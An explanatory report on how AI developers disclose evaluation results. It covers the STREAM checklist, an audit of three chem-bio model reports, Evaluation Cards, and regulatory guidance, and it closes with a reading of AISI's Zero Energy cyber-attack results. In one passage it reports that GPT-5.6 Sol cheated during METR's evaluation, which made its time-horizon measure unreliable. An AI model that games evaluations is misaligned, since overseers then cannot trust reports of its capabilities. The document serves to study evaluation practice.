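| Prompts, tools and harness | Crediting the model with a gain that came from the harness |
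| Budget, and how testers divided it among runs | Mistaking the point where the tokens ran out for the model's limit |
| Number of attempts, and which answers counted | Taking the best of many attempts for typical performance |
| Grader and scoring rules, including the treatment of cheating | Ranking models by differences in marking |
| Discarded runs, and the reason for discarding them | Overlooking failures that the success rate leaves out |
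| Results for each task | Mistaking luck for progress, because nobody can run a paired test |
| Score of a person or an older model on the same test | Misjudging whether the score is high |
| Result that would have changed the conclusion | Missing a threshold that moved after the test |

Most of these facts take only a line or two to report, and leaving out even one can mislead readers. In June 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol with a record score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 88.8 as a single model, compared with 88.0 for GPT-5.5, and 91.9 in "ultra mode", in which it hands parts of the work to other agents. OpenAI published both of Sol's scores. If it had published only the higher one, Sol would have appeared to lead GPT-5.5 by 3.9 points, although 3.1 of those points came from the change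 of mode.

### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 combined results from two versions of the model. OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks and the outside experts' red teaming used a near-final version, while several other safety tests used the released version. OpenAI explained that the last round of training had mainly improved how well the model followed instructions and formats, and judged that the earlier results still applied.

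That judgement may have been right, but readers had no way to check it. Better instruction following can raise a capability score, because a model that solves a problem but submits the answer in the wrong format usually fails. The card's evidence on the most serious risks described a model slightly different from the product, and anyone who quoted those scores as o1's was assuming that the difference didn't matter.

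Developers often have to test before training ends because a full set of dangerous-capability tests can take weeks, so the version they test may differ from the final model. They can limit this problem by naming the model version beside each result and repeating a few of the most important tests on the final version, roughly as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3 Pro.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist that lets outsiders score how much a developer has disclosed. Tegan McCaslin and seven co-authors published it in August 2025, after consulting experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It doesn't cover red teaming or uplift studies.

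The checklist has 28 items in six groups:

- *Threat relevance.* Developers should explain which threat the test relates to, state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and give an example question with an answer.
- *Construction and scoring.* They should give the number and type of questions, explain where the marking criteria came from, and describe the graders. If people did the grading, readers should learn how often they agreed. If a model did it, readers should learn whether anyone checked its marks.
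- *Elicitation.* This group covers the exact model version, the safeguards that were active and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities.
- *Performance.* Developers should report a representative figure such as the mean, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.
- *Baseline.* They should show how people perform on the same test and how they recruited those people, or explain why a human comparison would not work and offer another.
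- *Interpretation.* They should connect their overall conclusion to the evidence and describe what evidence would have overturned it. They should also predict how models will perform in the near future, state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and report any notable disagreements.

Some items are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so 23 apply to a typical test. Each item has a minimum standard, which earns partial credit, and a fuller one.

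The last group matters even to readers who don't plan to repeat a test. A reader could know every setting behind a score of 55% and still not know whether a score of 65% would have delayed the release.

### Three reports measured against STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently and wrote down their reasons, but only one did the first scoring of the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

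Together, the three reports met 16 of the 23 items at least partly and 8 of them fully, counting an item as met if any one report met it. No single report came close to that total. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partly for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The companies could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying one another. Google DeepMind, for example, was the only one to give confidence intervals for its virology test, but it left out human scores, which the other two gave.

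None of the three reports met the remaining seven items. Reed and colleagues highlight three of these: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion. Incomplete elicitation details especially weaken a claim that a model lacks an ability.

Google DeepMind's report gave no human scores, so readers could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models. In their audit, Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison slightly favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had faced a harder version.

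The other example comes from the same virology test. When OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer for each question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later asked both models to identify all the correct answers.

| Version of the virology test | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify every correct answer | 35% | 44% |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than its predecessor. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version of the test may have reached their ceiling. But a ceiling at 59% would be unusual, and OpenAI had also used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. However, OpenAI did not warn readers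 that the choice of format could hide an improvement, although it gave that kind of warning when it altered the laboratory protocol test.

The audit's scores measure disclosure, not test quality, so a developer could document a weak test perfectly and score well. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, which probably helped them apply it consistently but made them less likely to question its choice of items. They acknowledge that reasonable people could score some items differently. They chose companies that were already among the most open, and the reports all came out before STREAM existed, so the results don't show how the whole industry performs or how companies responded to the standard.

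### Gaps in public results as a whole

Later evidence suggests that the gaps extend beyond biology and beyond 2025. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that five reported no elicitation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

One system gathers existing evaluation records into a single format and attaches four signals to them. The first flags missing settings, such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length and whether reasoning was on. The second measures how complete the documentation is. The third shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result. The fourth, comparability, flags cases where two results come from different setups or where organisations report diverging scores for the same model and test.

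The system also records exactly what a score refers to, because two results labelled "MATH" might come from different questions. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis.

In the collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside group had filled in the relevant fields 16.6% of the time and the developer 0.0%. Some of these gaps may be in the database but not in the original reports, since a developer may describe a setting in prose that nobody enters into the database.

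98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Among the few groups with results from several organisations, 51.9% had scores that differed by more than the 5% threshold. The comparability signal can detect a disagreement only in these few groups, so for all other results, the absence of a warning about diverging scores may just mean that nobody has tried to reproduce the number.

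Reuel and colleagues chose automatic collection partly because developers have seldom adopted forms they have to fill in by hand. Automatic collection can't recover facts that nobody published, but a checklist such as STREAM can show developers what to add.

### Which requirements are binding?

STREAM and Evaluation Cards have no legal force, and neither does NIST AI 800-2, the draft US guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. It intends the practices for voluntary adoption, so even a final version would not oblige anyone to follow them. The draft covers more subjects than STREAM, including AI agents, and devotes one of its three parts to analysing and reporting results. It is written mainly for the technical staff who run tests, although NIST also sought comments from people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists. One of its principles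 for designing a test is comparability, which readers can judge only if testers publish their settings.

The European Union's code of practice has more force because a law, the AI Act, backs it. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. They must show compliance, either by signing the voluntary code or by other means.

Under Appendix 3 of the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories' evaluations should be valid and reproducible, and should use the matched elicitation described earlier. Signatories document their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so the regulator might be able to check claims that outside researchers can't.

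### Reasons for withholding detail

Full disclosure would sometimes be harmful. A sample question about a pathogen could help someone build a weapon, and a published test set can end up in the next model's training data. A detailed account of how testers drew out a dangerous ability could serve as instructions for attackers or reveal valuable methods to competitors.

Reed and colleagues propose a partial remedy for each of these. A developer can black out the name of the pathogen and leave the rest of the question intact. It can publish one question instead of the whole set. Anthropic's report on Claude 4, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and one redacted example would have shown whether they required planning or only the recall of facts. For sensitive elicitation methods, the developer can publish what it safely can and show the rest to an independent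 group, which publicly confirms that the work met a good standard. STREAM gives credit for this confirmation if the developer explains that it left something out for security reasons.

Thresholds are more difficult to disclose, because a company that makes holistic judgements may not want to commit itself to a single score. Reed and colleagues suggest that the company publish an indicative set of results that would raise its estimate of the risk, without promising to follow it mechanically. Anthropic already gave thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how it would combine the results into a decision.

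These reasons don't apply to most of what the reports left out. The number of runs, the token limit and the experts' average score would rarely help anyone build a weapon. Some of the human scores that Google DeepMind left out were already in public papers.

Outside review also has limits, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risks. But METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post.

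That approval did not keep out unflattering findings, including the cheating that made Sol's time horizon unreliable. According to Buntz, METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research work and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. An unreliable time horizon could not establish this by itself, so readers have to rely partly on METR's wider access and judgement. They also can't know whether OpenAI asked for anything to be removed. But they have more to go on than OpenAI's word, because METR chose its own tests and explained the conditions it worked under.

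### A close reading of the Zero Energy results

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, is a good test of how far readers can check a well-documented result. Its main finding is that both Astra models broke into the simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The network has three separately administered sections, for corporate work, management and research. The models began on an attacker's machine with no login details and had to recover the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password. The security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

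Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, after AISI excluded a twelfth run that an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut short. Because AISI disclosed the exclusion, readers can calculate that counting that run as a failure would lower GPT-6 Astra's success rate only to 92%.

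The typical run was longer than some headlines suggested. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that this was its fastest run and cost about $50. The model's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A company deciding how quickly its defenders need to react should consider both the fastest run and the median.

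The next table compares the conditions of the test with those of a real attack on a well-run company.

| Condition | Effect on the models' chance of success | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Raises it | Public versions may refuse or trigger monitoring |
| No security team | Raises it | Nobody investigates alerts or shuts the attacker out |
| Router fault | Raises it | The models could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines |
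| Some Windows protections off | Raises it | Stored login secrets are easier to steal |
| Patches from before September 2026 | Probably raises it | Later fixes may have closed some weaknesses |
| Narrow goal | Raises it | The models didn't have to steal data or stay hidden |
| Hardened network with no planted route | Lowers it, compared with attacks on most companies | Fewer mistakes are available to exploit |
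| Internet off | Probably lowers it | The models could not look up research or download tools |
| No human guide, and room for a better harness or bigger budget | Lowers it | A skilled attacker could add all three |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear | There is less to search, but nobody to deceive and no neglected machine to exploit |

The Straits Times reports that AISI called its findings a "conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling". That is correct for what these models can do to this network from this starting point, but not for whether they could break into it from outside. The router fault gave them a head start, so the result could overstate their chances of breaking in.

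Counting the rows on each side would not show which way the setup biases the result overall, because the effects differ in size and nobody has measured most of them. For example, the router fault hardly matters if the models could have broken into the outer machines within an hour, but it accounts for the whole result if they would never have got past those machines. AISI plans to separate these possibilities in the next version of the test, which will have one starting position outside the network and one inside.

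The number of runs also doesn't show how widely the result applies. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which suggests that it can break into this network reliably, with a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. But every run attacked the same network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into 78% of hardened networks. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre made a broader claim, about many networks, when he said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. According to Help Net Security, he based this partly on the security practices his organisation commonly encounters. Many of these are presumably weaker than Zero Energy's.

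The report usefully discloses two facts that developers often omit. According to Diario TI, AISI had expected that no public model would complete Zero Energy in 2026, so readers can compare the result with a prediction. Diario TI also reports that the GPT-6.2 Astra tested between 10 and 13 November was a pre-release version. OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month, so the two versions are unlikely to differ much, but the twelve successes are results for the pre-release version.

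### Did GPT-5.6 Sol face the same conditions?

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is the report's main evidence of rapid progress, and it depends on all three models having had the same setup. Some conditions matched. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that all three models ran on Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards disabled, so safeguards don't explain Sol's failure. AISI also says it kept the internet off in all its evaluations.

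The rest of the setup may still have differed despite these matches, so a full comparison also requires Sol's number of attempts, token limit, harness and starting position.

The number of attempts is the least worrying of these. If Sol had only three of the 15 runs and were as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that the only three failures would all be Sol's would be 1 in 455, so luck is a poor explanation even with so few runs.

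A difference in token budget would matter more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they finished. If Sol had a limit like that and the Astra models did not, the difference in budget would account for part of the gap.

How the router fault affects the comparison depends on whether Sol had the same advantage. AISI wrote that the fault gave "the models" more access than it intended, while Mathur mentions it only in connection with the two Astra models. AISI presents the three models as part of one evaluation, so they probably all attacked the same faulty network. In that case Sol failed despite the extra access, which makes the Astra models' lead more impressive. If AISI tested Sol on a network without the fault, Sol faced a harder task and the comparison is unfair to it.

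A measure of partial progress would also help. AISI reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and had completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Zero Energy has no planned route and so no fixed list of steps, but a record of which machines Sol reached would serve the same purpose. A model that stopped one machine short of the research section would be much closer to Astra than one that never got past the first server, although both would score zero.
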